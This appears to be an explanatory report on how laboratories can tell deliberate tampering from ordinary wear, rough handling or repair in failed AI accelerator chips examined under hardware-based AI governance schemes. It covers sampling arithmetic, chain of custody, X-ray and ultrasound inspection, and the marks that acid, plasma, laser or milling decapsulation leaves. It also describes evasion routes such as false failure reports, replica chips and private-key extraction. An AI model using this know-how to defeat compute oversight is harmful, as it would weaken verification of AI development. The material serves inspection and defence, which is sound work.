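# Telling deliberate tampering from wear and accidental damage in failed AI chips

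## Why a failed AI chip raises the question of tampering

Failure analysis is laboratory work that finds where, how and, if possible, why an electronic component failed. Chip makers routinely do it when a customer returns a dead part. Engineers test the part, X-ray it, open it and look for damage, then pass what they learn to the designers or the factory. This work could also help in governing artificial intelligence, because several proposals rely on inspectors to check that nobody has interfered with the security features inside the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. These chips also break for ordinary reasons, and an owner who hands over a dead one will usually say that it wore out or overheated. The inspector then has to judge whether the marks on the chip fit that account or whether somebody opened it to get at the circuits.

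Tampering here means deliberate physical interference with a chip to read or change something its designers meant to protect. One obvious target is the chip's private key, a secret number the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not. A chip's circuits may also restrict which software it runs or keep a record of its work, and an owner who wants to break a rule unnoticed would gain by disabling either function.

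### The parts of an accelerator

These chips are data-centre accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, which are processors built for the huge numbers of parallel multiplications that AI models need. Each accelerator is built on a circuit board, either a card that slots into a server or a module that shares a baseboard with several others. Voltage regulators on the board lower the supply to the roughly one volt that the processor needs. An accelerator can draw several hundred watts, so at that voltage hundreds of amperes flow into a piece of silicon smaller than a playing card. A cooler, either a finned metal block or a plate with liquid running through it, presses on top, with a thin layer of heat-conducting material in between.

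The cooler sits on top of the package, which is everything that holds, connects and protects the silicon. Some packages have a metal lid glued over the top, so nobody can reach the silicon from above without disturbing the lid. Others have a stiff ring around the edge to stop the package from bending but leave the silicon bare, so removing the cooler exposes it.

The package holds several dies, which are pieces of silicon that carry circuits. The largest is the processor die (some designs have more than one). Beside it are the memory stacks, each a pile of thin memory dies with vertical connections through them. In many designs, the processor and memory sit on a shared interposer, a thin slab, often of silicon, whose fine wiring carries data between them. The interposer rests on the substrate, a small rigid circuit board that spreads the connections out to a spacing the main board can match.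 Solder bumps join each level to the next, and range from a few hundredths of a millimetre across under the dies to around half a millimetre under the substrate. A hard filler surrounds the smaller bumps and takes up some of the mechanical strain.

The processor die usually lies face down. Its transistors, 80 billion of them on an H100, are in a very thin layer at the lower face. More than a dozen layers of metal wiring lie beneath them, on the solder side, and the narrowest wires are only tens of nanometres wide. The side facing the cooler is plain silicon, so an examiner who removes the cooler and lid sees no circuits and has to look through the silicon with infrared light or remove material.

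### Symptom, mechanism and root cause

Suppose someone comes home to find water on the kitchen floor, which is the symptom. A plumber finds a split pipe and concludes that the water inside froze, expanded and burst the metal, which is the mechanism. The root cause is whatever allowed the pipe to freeze. Perhaps the boiler broke down during a cold week, or perhaps a lodger turned the heating off out of spite. The split looks the same either way, so the plumber has to check the boiler and the thermostat to find out which happened.

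Failure analysts likewise separate symptom, failure mechanism and root cause. A server no longer detecting one of its accelerators is a symptom. The failure mechanism is the physical process that damaged the part, such as metal melting and joining a power line to ground. The root cause is the event or act that started that process. For melted metal, the candidates include a faulty regulator, a technician's mistake and an attack that went wrong.

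Tampering is a possible root cause of a chip's failure, and laboratory evidence tends to be weakest on root causes. But opening a chip often leaves marks that can help an examiner, whether or not the chip later fails. The tampering and the failure can also be unrelated. For example, somebody may have opened an accelerator and returned it to service, only for it to fail a year later from a cracked solder joint. The failure would then have an innocent explanation even though the chip had been tampered with. An examiner who has explained a failure therefore still needs to check for tampering before clearing the owner.

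### How far an attack enters the chip

Security researchers classify physical attacks by how deep they go into the chip. *Hardware security of silicon chips* (Skorobogatov, 2010), a set of lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, gives the usual definitions. A non-invasive attack observes or manipulates the device without physically harming it, for example by measuring changes in its power consumption, and normally leaves no evidence of tampering. A semi-invasive attack removes package material to reach the die, a step known as decapsulation, but leaves the die's internal structure intact. An invasive attack penetrates the device and either leaves evidence or destroys the chip.

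Invasive attacks include microprobing, in which the attacker touches internal wires with fine needles to read or force signals, and circuit edits, which change a finished chip's wiring. Attackers usually make circuit edits with a focused ion beam, which cuts or deposits material at nanometre scale. Skorobogatov describes non-invasive attacks as cheap, semi-invasive attacks as affordable, and invasive attacks as expensive and requiring skilled people and time.

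An undamaged package is evidence against an invasive attack but hardly any evidence against a non-invasive one. The definitions of these classes fit some accelerators awkwardly, because Skorobogatov's examples are mostly small microcontrollers, whose makers seal the die inside the package. On an accelerator with a bare die, a technician who changes the cooler exposes the back of the silicon during routine maintenance, without decapsulation. Signs of access to the die are therefore weaker evidence of tampering on such a part, and marks in the silicon itself matter more.

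### Innocent ways to fail

Most failed accelerators presumably have nothing to do with tampering. Some wear out. In electromigration, high current slowly pushes metal atoms along a wire, leaving voids in one place and small mounds of metal in another. Solder joints crack after many cycles of heating and cooling because the materials on either side expand by different amounts.

Other parts fail suddenly. Electrical overstress, meaning voltage, current or power beyond a part's rated limit, can melt wiring in an instant, and a badly seated cooler or a coolant leak can overheat the whole package. People also drop modules, bend connectors, and chip the edge of a bare die by tightening the cooler unevenly.

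Rework, which means removing, repairing or resoldering a component after manufacture, can be hard to tell from tampering. A repair shop that replaces a processor package heats the board, lifts parts off it and cleans up afterwards. This work is deliberate and skilled, and it leaves traces. An earlier failure analysis is even harder to tell from tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies states with access to specialised failure-analysis laboratories as the actors who could carry out the most intrusive attacks, and manufacturers use the same equipment to find faults. If a manufacturer's engineers once opened a chip for this purpose, the opened package and the cuts in the silicon may closely resemble an attacker's, and the service records may be more useful than a microscope for identifying the cause.

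### Why governance proposals depend on the distinction

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for a government or treaty body to check that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, would save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of the owner's chips, on site or at a neutral location, and compare the fingerprints with the owner's account of its training runs.

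Shavit calls for physical inspection, rather than relying on remote reports from the chips alone, because hardware-security specialists generally expect an owner with unlimited access to a chip to be able to defeat its protections. But most hardware attacks, Shavit writes, damage the chip in ways that would be "nearly-impossible to hide" from a later inspection, especially if the packaging is tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves marks an inspector can find.

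Shavit's claim is plausible for invasive attacks, which Skorobogatov also expects to leave evidence, but much less so for attacks that never enter the package. Shavit states it as a general observation, without trials on AI chips, and seems to assume the chip still works. Damage from tampering may be easy to miss on a burned die, even if it would stand out on a healthy one.

The steps of the proposed inspection show how much a failure takes away:

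- The inspector confirms that the serial number matches the chip drawn for the sample, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it. A dead chip cannot report the number stored in its circuits, so only the physical marking is left.
- The inspector reads the log of fingerprints. If the firmware kept the log in the chip's own memory, it may now be out of reach. Shavit also considers a version in which each chip sends its fingerprints to a trusted server, and there the record up to the failure would survive.
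- The inspector checks that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanisms, such as the one that admits only approved firmware. On a failed chip this check has to carry most of the weight, and the damage may run through the very area that matters.

A dishonest owner could break a chip deliberately to avoid inspection. Shavit's scheme assumes a "covert adversary", one who breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing an inspection would itself suggest guilt, as Shavit notes, but a broken chip just looks like bad luck. Excusing every broken chip would let this tactic work, but treating every one as a violation would mean repeatedly accusing honest operators, because any large data centre routinely loses accelerators.

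Inspectors would also have little time for each chip. In his staffing estimate, Shavit assumes that one person can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. That pace might leave enough time to read a log and look over the outside of a package. A full failure analysis of one complex part can take days or weeks, so suspicious or broken chips would have to go to a laboratory under a separate arrangement.

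Later proposals rely even more on visible traces. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that chips already on sale have many of the security features that governance would need. But their makers did not typically design those features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The report treats full tamper-proofing as a later goal and recommends tamper-evident chips as a "relatively feasible next step", sufficient wherever occasional physical inspection is possible. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

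Ansari goes further and argues that tamper evidence should be the standard in its own right, based on what different attackers are likely to do. Companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties would mostly attack software. Well-funded private groups could manage selected physical attacks. States could open chips, probe them and edit their circuits, but doing this to more than a few at a time would cost too much. Protection therefore has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and ensure that tampering by states leaves evidence inspectors can find. Ansari compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with their nuclear material.

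The argument is sensible on cost, but it has a weakness: the attacker whom inspectors need the evidence to catch is also the one best equipped to leave very little of it. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, which seems right for inspectors counting chips and reading serial numbers. But the same passage cites Brundage and colleagues, who placed destructive testing of hardware samples in their highest level of audit assurance and judged that level neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

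The US Chip Security Act would count periodic on-site audits among the accepted safeguards for exported chips, according to the committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill, and the Chip Security Act was probably one of them.

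The technical proposals give little detail on how an inspector should reach a verdict. Shavit gives the tamper check a single sentence. Ansari mentions cross-section analysis, which means cutting through a chip and studying the exposed face, but doesn't describe what a failure without tampering would look like there. The proposals implicitly assume a chip that still works, on which any unexplained mark is a reason for suspicion. A chip that has melted, cracked or been through a repair shop has marks all over it, most of them with innocent explanations, and the proposals don't specify which ones should count against its owner.

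## Choosing, preserving and testing the returned chip

An examiner can judge only the chip that reaches the laboratory, in the state it arrives in. Before anyone looks for damage, the owner has to report the failure and hand over the right chip, and inspectors have to decide which returned chips to examine fully. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later because taking a chip apart destroys some of the evidence.

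### Rules for failed chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is one of the few governance proposals that set rules for chips that fail. It concerns AI chips sealed in a protective enclosure with a small security processor, which would report on the chip's activity in a form that rival governments could check. Owners would have to discard failed devices in a verifiable way, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Each device would also log when it powered on and off, and owners would have to explain the off periods at inspection. This would make it harder to secretly take a chip out of service and tamper with it.

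Off periods deserve this attention partly because some protections may need electricity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that hardware would be vulnerable if its safeguards lapsed whenever it lost power, and suggests research into batteries and capacitors as backup. But the owner of a failed chip can easily explain a long off period. If a chip fails in March and reaches an inspector in June, its log looks the same whether the chip was in storage or being worked on during those months.

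A short deadline for returning failed chips would leave less time for unsupervised work on them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a similar deadline for random return requests, to show that the chip was still in the country. The US export-control agency would name a chip by serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby embassy or similar office. Where collection takes longer, inspectors could seal the chips or put cameras in the storeroom. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so a stack of them on a table is plainly not in use. However, a loose chip is easier to interfere with than one in a running server.

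Destroying a failed chip ensures that nobody can repair it and use it in secret, but it also destroys evidence of whether the chip was tampered with. Any examination therefore has to come first, and the laboratory should keep the remains until nobody disputes its findings. The destruction also needs supervision, because an adversary could try to divert chips from the facility meant to destroy them, as Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

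### The missing chips problem

Aarne and Petrie also describe a "missing chips problem". A government that wanted to break an agreement could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim to have lost them. The excuse is believable only because some chips really do go missing, and the more that do, the more chips a cheat can hide this way. A cheat could similarly claim that chips had broken down, wherever owners can write off a chip without presenting it for inspection.

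How many false failure reports could go unnoticed depends on how often chips really break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate is a rough estimate. At the same rate, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year. That number would typically vary by about 20 in either direction by chance, so 20 false reports would not stand out, but 450 would. In practice, more false reports could go unnoticed, because the expected rate also varies with the chip's model, age and cooling.

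False failure reports could not hide diversion on the scale that smugglers have already achieved. By the end of 2025, documented cases of diverted or missing chips amounted to the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At a breakdown rate of 0.45% a year, a fleet would need about 67 million chips to lose 300,000 in one year. False reports are more useful to somebody who needs only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that getting a powerful model out of a protected system might take just one compromised device.

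They suggest two remedies. The first is for owners to lose fewer chips, which would make the excuse less believable. The second is for chips to need a regularly renewed operating licence, a signed digital permit without which they stop working. The issuer could then refuse to renew the licence of any chip reported missing. This would rebuild confidence after honest losses, but it would do less against an owner who has tampered with the chip, since tampering could disable the licence check.

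A simpler rule for breakdowns is that the owner must hand over the dead chip. Shavit would keep a directory of who owns each chip, update it when chips are resold or damaged, and investigate if one owner loses a large number or reports them destroyed beyond recognition. Requiring the chip gives a laboratory something to examine when the owner's account can't be verified, but it also gives a dishonest owner a reason to hand over a substitute.

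### How many returns to examine

Inspectors could collect every failed chip, but they could not examine them all in depth. The parts laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center performs 20 to 30 failure analyses a year (Ochs, 2024, *Basics of Failure Analysis*). A laboratory that handled only one model of accelerator would presumably work faster, but it would still have to choose which chips to examine in depth.

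If 1% of the chips returned as failed have been tampered with, inspectors choosing at random need to examine about 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one case, even if their examination never misses tampering. The chance that all n chips in a sample are untouched is 0.99^n, which first falls below 10% at n = 230.

Real examinations will miss some cases. If *f* is the fraction of returns that somebody has tampered with, *d* is the chance that the examination recognises tampering when it is there, and *n* is the number of chips examined, then the chance *P* of finding at least one case is:

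P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n

Solving for the number of chips gives:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f × d), rounded up

If an examination catches 70% of cases, f × d is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, and the required sample rises from 230 to 328. For a 90% chance of success, the required sample is approximately 2.3 / (f × d), so halving either f or d roughly doubles it.

| Share of returns with tampering | Sample if the examination catches every case | Sample if it catches 70% of cases |
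|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 65 |
| 1% | 230 | 328 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,289 |

All these rates are illustrative. There seem to be no published figures for how common tampering is among failed AI chips or how often a laboratory would recognise it.

The formula assumes that inspectors draw at random from a complete list of failures. If the owner chooses the chips, or leaves some off the list, the result means very little. It also assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample. In a smaller pool, each untouched chip that inspectors rule out raises the chance that the next one was tampered with. With ten tampered chips among 1,000 returns, inspectors using a perfect examination need 205 chips instead of the 230 the formula gives.

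The weakest assumption is that the examination is equally likely to recognise every case of tampering. Some methods may leave nothing that the laboratory can see, in which case *d* is zero for those chips and no sample is large enough to detect them. The formula also ignores false alarms. If the laboratory wrongly flagged 1% of untouched chips, a sample of 230 would produce about two false alarms, so a single positive result needs further checks before anyone treats it as a violation.

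Shavit uses a formula of the same form for working chips, replacing *f* with the share of an owner's chips that took part in a forbidden training run and *d* with the chance that a given one of those chips saved a fingerprint of the model. For a run of about 10^25 calculations by an owner of 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of detection takes 771 samples a year. Sampling works well there because a large run has to use many chips, but tampering can involve just one. If an operator returns 450 failed chips in a year and has tampered with one, inspectors would have to examine 405 of them without error for a 90% chance of finding it.

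Aarne and Petrie apply similar arithmetic to new devices leaving the factory. Testing one in every 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. (Their footnote labels the formula as the chance of catching none, which is a slip.)

A sensible programme would probably give every return a quick external check, then fully examine a random sample and any chip with a specific warning sign, such as a broken seal or an unexplained off period. The laboratory should count the random and the suspicious chips separately, because only the random sample can be used to estimate how common tampering is among the rest of the returns.

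### Receiving the chip

Once inspectors have chosen a chip, they need a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who has held it and when. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using such a record to make the latest holder responsible if a chip is diverted. A laboratory also needs the record to work out who could have caused any damage. A corner of a bare die might have been chipped in the data centre, in transit or at the laboratory, and without signed handovers and photographs each party can blame the others.

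A badly packed chip could arrive with electrical damage that it did not have when it was sent. Olney (2013), in *Eliminating the Top Causes of Customer-Attributable Integrated Circuit Failures*, explains that a statically charged chip can discharge in about a nanosecond when it touches metal, and that ordinary plastic and bubble wrap should be kept well away from unprotected parts. The chip should travel in an antistatic bag inside sealed packaging, still attached to its board, because detaching it would disturb the solder joints.

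Shavit would let owners remove sensitive components, such as storage, before sending hardware to a neutral site. This protects their data, but it also leaves fresh tool marks and may remove useful records. Inspectors should watch the removal, or at least have photographs from before and after it.

#### Establishing identity

Serial numbers are weak evidence of a chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could move a chip's identifier to a different chip, or submit a replica with the correct number. They describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped illegally to China. Paperwork may be no more reliable, as Olney notes that sellers of counterfeit chips can produce labels and documents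 practically indistinguishable from genuine ones.

For a working chip, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check, called attestation, in which inspectors power the chip on and have it prove its identity with its private key. Inspectors could also expose a replica server by testing whether it runs. Neither check is much use when the owner has already said that the chip is dead, because inspectors would be suspicious of a non-working replica among running servers but would expect to find one that doesn't work in a box of failed chips.

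Some failed chips can still attest to their identity. An accelerator with a faulty memory stack, for example, may start up far enough to respond to an attestation request. The laboratory should try this early if a preliminary electrical check shows that it is safe to apply power. If the chip can't respond, the examiner has to rely on physical features. The markings on the package, and later those on the dies inside, should match the manufacturer's records. Photographs taken at installation would be even better, since small scratches and irregularities are difficult to reproduce on another part. An examiner who still can't establish the chip's identity should report that separately, because the findings may concern a different chip.

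#### Photographs and records

The laboratory should photograph the hardware from every side, including the connectors, screws, labels and seals, before cleaning or loosening anything. Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs with the time and location attached for on-site inspections, stored with the facility's compliance record. A laboratory would want the same, plus a scale in each close-up so that others can measure the marks later.

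The service history should list when the chip entered use, who has changed its cooler or repaired its board, and whether the manufacturer has ever opened it. Error logs can show whether the chip had memory errors for weeks before it failed or stopped suddenly during normal operation. Records from neighbouring machines also help, because a power surge or coolant leak often affects more than one machine.

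The owner usually runs the servers that store these records, so they are evidence from an interested party. Copies held elsewhere, such as a warranty claim sent to the manufacturer at the time, deserve more weight. The examiner should also compare the records with each other. If the maintenance record shows that a technician removed a chip on Monday but the power log shows it running on Wednesday, somebody made a mistake or invented an entry.

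### Reference chips

An examiner who finds an odd mark needs to know whether untouched chips have it too. The best comparison is an undamaged chip from the same production lot, a batch the factory made together from the same materials.

*Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a different kind of part. A laboratory punctured three sealed packages from one lot and analysed the gas inside. Two contained almost pure nitrogen. The third contained about 19% oxygen, close to the level in ordinary air, and traces of a fluorocarbon, a type of chemical used in leak testing. Some manufacturers seal parts in dry air, so the oxygen alone might have seemed normal. Comparison with the other two packages showed that its seal had leaked.

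The primer by Lilani and colleagues describes destructive physical analysis, in which a laboratory takes apart a few good components to check the quality of the lot. The US military standard for this work calls for 2% of a lot or five parts, whichever is greater, up to 30. The primer reports that laboratories most often use one to five, depending on cost. Accelerators are expensive, so the number will tend to be near the bottom of that range. With only one or two reference chips, the examiner can recognise a mark that every chip has but may not learn about a harmless one that appears on one chip in 20.

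Matching lots is also harder for an accelerator package, because its processor die, memory stacks and substrate come from separate production lines, often at different companies. Two packages assembled on the same day can contain dies from different batches, so the examiner should match the reference to whichever part is in question. A chip that has spent a similar time in the same data centre would also help, because a new chip shows what the manufacturer made but not how two years of heat changes it.

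Inspections before a chip enters service could supply much of this baseline. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. The methods include X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. If the laboratory has an earlier X-ray of the returned chip, it can compare the two states directly instead of guessing how the chip used to look.

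Reference chips are also useful when the damage is so severe that it destroys whatever started the failure, which Ochs notes happens occasionally. Ideally, the laboratory then puts a similar part under the same stress and stops the test early enough to see how the damage begins. For an accelerator, this could use up several working chips to explain a single failure.

### The order of examination

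Ochs sets out the usual sequence:

1. Review the background information.
2. Examine the outside of the part and use non-destructive methods.
3. Verify the fault electrically.
4. Open the part or cut into it.
5. Analyse the evidence.
6. Reach a conclusion.

Analysts often go round part of this sequence again when a finding calls for another technique.

One of Ochs's cases shows why analysts sometimes have to look beneath the surface of the die. A microcircuit had an unexpected short circuit between its supply and ground pins. The analysts found nothing wrong with the package using a microscope and X-rays, and electrical measurements confirmed the short. They removed the lid, inspected the surface of the die and again found no damage. They then mapped the magnetic field of the current to see where it was flowing, and removed the layers of material there. They found that electrical overstress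 had damaged the chip under a bond pad, the metal area where a wire connects to the die.

Every destructive step in such a case trades one kind of evidence for another. The table applies this to an accelerator.

| Step | What the examiner gains | What the step erases |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cooler | A view of the lid or bare silicon | The undisturbed heat-conducting layer and the original screw tightness |
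| Unsoldering the package | Access to the underside | The original solder joints, including cracks and signs of earlier soldering |
| Removing the lid | Access to the dies | The glue seam, which may show an earlier opening |
| Thinning the back of the die | A clearer infrared view of the circuits | Scratches, polish marks and residues on the silicon |
| Cutting a cross-section | A side view through joints and wiring | All the material ground away to reach that face |
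| Stripping the wiring layer by layer | Damage buried in lower layers | Each layer removed, with any cuts or added metal in it |

In ordinary failure analysis, the examiner can hurry through some of these steps because it usually doesn't matter how neatly the lid was glued. In a tampering case, the glue may matter more than the fault, and the quickest way to find the cause of failure can destroy the best evidence that the package was opened. When the two conflict, the examiner should record the traces of access first, since the electrical fault will normally still be there afterwards.

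Even non-destructive tests can disturb evidence. Lilani and colleagues list one in which a machine shakes a sealed part and detects loose particles by their sound. Ochs reports that failure analysts seldom use it, because the shaking could dislodge the particle causing a short. Acoustic microscopy, which uses sound to find gaps inside a package, requires submerging the part in liquid. That could wash away surface residues, so the examiner should photograph and sample them first. Examiners also take X-rays and other images of the package early for the same reason.

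Ochs advises analysts to document their steps "to avoid finger-pointing in the future". Finger-pointing is almost certain in a dispute between governments. The owner's experts should be able to attend, or at least see the images and raise objections before each irreversible step, because they can't repeat the work once the part has been destroyed.

### Confirming the fault

The examiner next checks that the chip has the fault its owner reported. A failed accelerator may have nothing wrong with its processor or memory, since a dead voltage regulator or a dirty connector can produce the same symptom. The examiner therefore starts by testing the supply lines on the board, without powering up the package.

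Analysts check the package with curve tracing. They gradually raise a small, limited voltage between two contacts and measure the current. A short circuit lets through a large current almost at once, and a broken connection lets through almost none. The curve from a reference chip shows what is normal for that pair of contacts. Analysts keep the current low because a fault consisting of a thin bridge of metal can melt under full power, destroying the evidence.

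If those measurements look safe, the laboratory can power the accelerator on a known-good board and run functional tests. Some faults appear only when the chip is hot or heavily loaded, so a brief test at room temperature isn't enough. The examiner should record the test conditions as well as the result and compare both with the owner's account. If the owner reported sudden death from a power surge but the only fault is a slowly worsening memory stack, the examiner should check the service history again, although the owner may have made an honest misdiagnosis. It makes sense to spend time finding a fault's exact location only after confirming the fault.

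### When no fault appears

Olney, who worked at the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that for most manufacturers the largest category of returns is parts that pass every electrical test. Manufacturers label these parts "no trouble found" (NTF) or a similar name such as "No Fault Indicated". Olney's account is not enough to estimate a rate for AI accelerators, because it gives no percentage, covers integrated circuits in general and is more than a decade old.

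The reasons a returned chip may show no fault in testing are mostly innocent. A customer may narrow a fault down to a handful of components and return them all, although at most one or two are bad. The chip may also be working as designed in a circuit that uses it incorrectly. Data centres have reason to replace a suspect accelerator before investigating, because one unreliable accelerator can interrupt a job running on thousands. Cleaning a contact or reseating a module during removal can also fix the problem before the chip reaches the laboratory.

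An NTF result means only that the chip passed particular tests under particular conditions. The owner may still have been honest, since the fault may be intermittent or may have been elsewhere in the server. But the result weakens a claim that the chip burned out permanently. If the owner has used that claim to explain a month with the power off, inspectors have good reason to ask what happened during the month.

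An NTF result reveals even less about whether anyone tampered with the chip. Production tests look for manufacturing faults and check that the chip calculates correctly. Someone could read out a secret key or disable a single security function without breaking anything those tests cover. The laboratory should therefore test the security features directly. Thiergart and colleagues list suitable checks for new accelerators: whether the chip blocks the host computer from its protected memory, produces valid proofs of identity and rejects unsigned code. A failure in one of these checks would be more informative than any number of correct calculations. But a pass would not rule out a stolen key, because copying a key does not stop the original from working.

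A working chip is easier to examine than a failed one. It can report its ID, its logs are more likely to be readable, and no melted metal hides the areas of interest. It is also worth a lot of money, so its owner will want it back intact and inspectors will be tempted to stop at non-destructive tests. If they always did, the random sample for destructive testing would exclude the chips most likely to preserve clear traces of tampering. Inspectors should draw that sample before testing for faults, and compensate the owner when they have to destroy a working chip.

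## Examining the package for opening, rough handling and repair

Electrical tests show whether a chip works, but somebody may have opened it either way. The examiner therefore inspects the package before taking anything apart, using ordinary light for the outside and X-rays and ultrasound for the inside. Finding marks is often easier than working out who left them, because technicians, repair shops and counterfeiters leave many of the same marks as an attacker.

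### Light, X-rays and ultrasound

Optical inspection covers every surface that light can reach. Low-angle lighting brings out shallow scratches, and ultraviolet makes many glues and soldering residues glow. *An Overview of Non-Destructive Testing Methods for Integrated Circuit Packaging Inspection* (Aryan, Sampath and Sohn, 2018) gives the resolution of automated optical systems as about one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre. Most tool marks are far larger. Visible light can't show anything below an opaque surface, so it misses all of an accelerator's circuits.

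X-ray imaging measures how much of a beam each part of the package absorbs. Solder and copper absorb strongly, while silicon, glue and plastic hardly show. X-rays are therefore good at finding an extra wire, a missing solder bump or an unfamiliar component, but poor at finding a change of glue or a thin gap between two layers. A single image also superimposes all the layers of the package, so one bump can hide another. Computed tomography (CT) avoids this by combining images from many angles into a three-dimensional model.

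Aryan and colleagues report that the finest X-ray sources can resolve details down to one micrometre, and that improved systems have found voids about two micrometres wide in solder bumps. These figures apply to small areas. If the detector is 3,000 pixels wide and the package is 60 millimetres wide, an image of the whole package has 20 micrometres per pixel, and covering it at one micrometre per pixel takes 20 × 20 = 400 separate fields. At 3 to 10 minutes each, the time Aryan and colleagues report for a CT scan of a package holding several chips, 400 scans would take 20 to 67 hours. A laboratory would more sensibly scan the whole package coarsely, then scan only the places that look wrong at fine resolution.

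The examiner compares the images with a reference chip or the maker's design files to decide what looks wrong. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes laying the images over the intended layout, often with automated image processing, to reveal added wiring and other foreign structures.

None of these scans can show the chip's narrowest wires. X-ray ptychography can map individual transistors, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) classes it as non-destructive. But Rahman, Shi and colleagues point out in *Physical Inspection & Attack* that the samples have to be as small as a few tens of micrometres, so the examiner would first have to cut up the die. They also warn that any source of energy can disturb the electric charge that some memories use to store data without power. If the chip's logs may still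 be readable, the laboratory should try to read them before a long CT scan.

An acoustic microscope works with echoes. *A Survey of Detection Methods for Die Attachment and Wire Bonding Defects* (2022) sets out the process: a transducer turns an electrical burst into ultrasound, a lens focuses the sound on the package, and the transducer turns the returning echo back into an electrical signal. Part of the sound reflects wherever the material changes, and nearly all of it reflects at an air gap. Ultrasound is therefore very good at finding delamination, where two layers that should be bonded have come apart, even when the gap is too thin to show on an X-ray. The delay of an echo gives its depth:

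depth = speed of sound × delay / 2

Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres a second, so an echo from the far side of a die 0.78 millimetres thick returns after about 186 nanoseconds. If the echo returns much sooner than on a reference chip, the die is thinner, and somebody may have ground it down.

Higher-frequency sound has a shorter wavelength, so it resolves finer detail, but it doesn't reach as deep. Aryan and colleagues give a usual range of 15 to 300 megahertz for package inspection. At 300 megahertz the wavelength in silicon is about 28 micrometres, roughly the size of the smallest solder bumps in an accelerator. Edges also distort the echoes and hide defects near them, which makes it harder to inspect the lid glue at the edge of the package and the edges of a bare die, where it tends to chip.

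Stacked packages are even harder to inspect with ultrasound. *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging* (Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, 2025) explains that the many thin layers reflect, scatter and weaken the sound, which makes a defect difficult to locate. It recommends combining ultrasound with CT, because CT detects differences in density and ultrasound detects poor contact between layers.

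### Access to the back of the silicon

Unlike a chip sealed in moulded plastic, an accelerator has at most a lid over the back of its silicon. The back is a useful place for an attacker to start. Rahman and colleagues call it defenceless because it gives direct access to the layer that holds the transistors.

NVIDIA's product pictures of the H100 appear to show bare silicon inside a stiffening frame. Construction varies between models and generations, so the examiner should use the manufacturer's drawing of the exact part.

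Technicians have good reasons to expose this surface. Lenovo's service instructions for one water-cooled H100 and H200 server call for cleaning the hardware with an alcohol pad, then applying new putty pads and phase-change material, a heat-conducting layer that softens as it warms. Afterward, the heat-conducting layer is newer than the rest of the machine and the surface beneath it is unusually clean. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* covers a different design, in which the processor and its heat sink come out as one unit. A technician can swap that unit without exposing the chip, so a fresh heat-conducting layer would need more explanation there.

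A disturbed layer of thermal paste shows only that somebody lifted the cooler. The examiner should still sample the paste before wiping it off. Two different pastes on one chip are consistent with careless servicing, but abrasive grains in the paste are harder to explain by a cooler change.

A disturbed lid is better evidence, because routine servicing leaves the lid in place. If somebody has removed and reglued it, it may sit slightly off-centre or at a different height, or have old glue under the new. The main innocent explanation is an earlier failure analysis, which the manufacturer should be able to confirm.

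### Traces of opening

Rahman and colleagues classify methods of removing package material by how selective they are. Acid and plasma, an electrically charged gas, remove some materials and leave others, whereas milling and polishing remove all the materials they reach. Moulding plastic contains many tiny glass particles, whose condition helps an examiner tell the methods apart.

Acid dissolves the plastic and carries away the loosened glass particles, typically leaving a hollow with rounded walls. Nearby copper may look etched, and chemical analysis may find salts containing nitrogen or sulphur. Plasma also removes the plastic but tends to leave the glass behind as a chalky powder, sometimes with traces of fluorine from the gas. A laser chars the edges of the opening and can melt the glass into beads, often in evenly spaced lines where the beam passed. Milling leaves parallel grooves and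 a flat floor, and cuts through both glass particles and metal.

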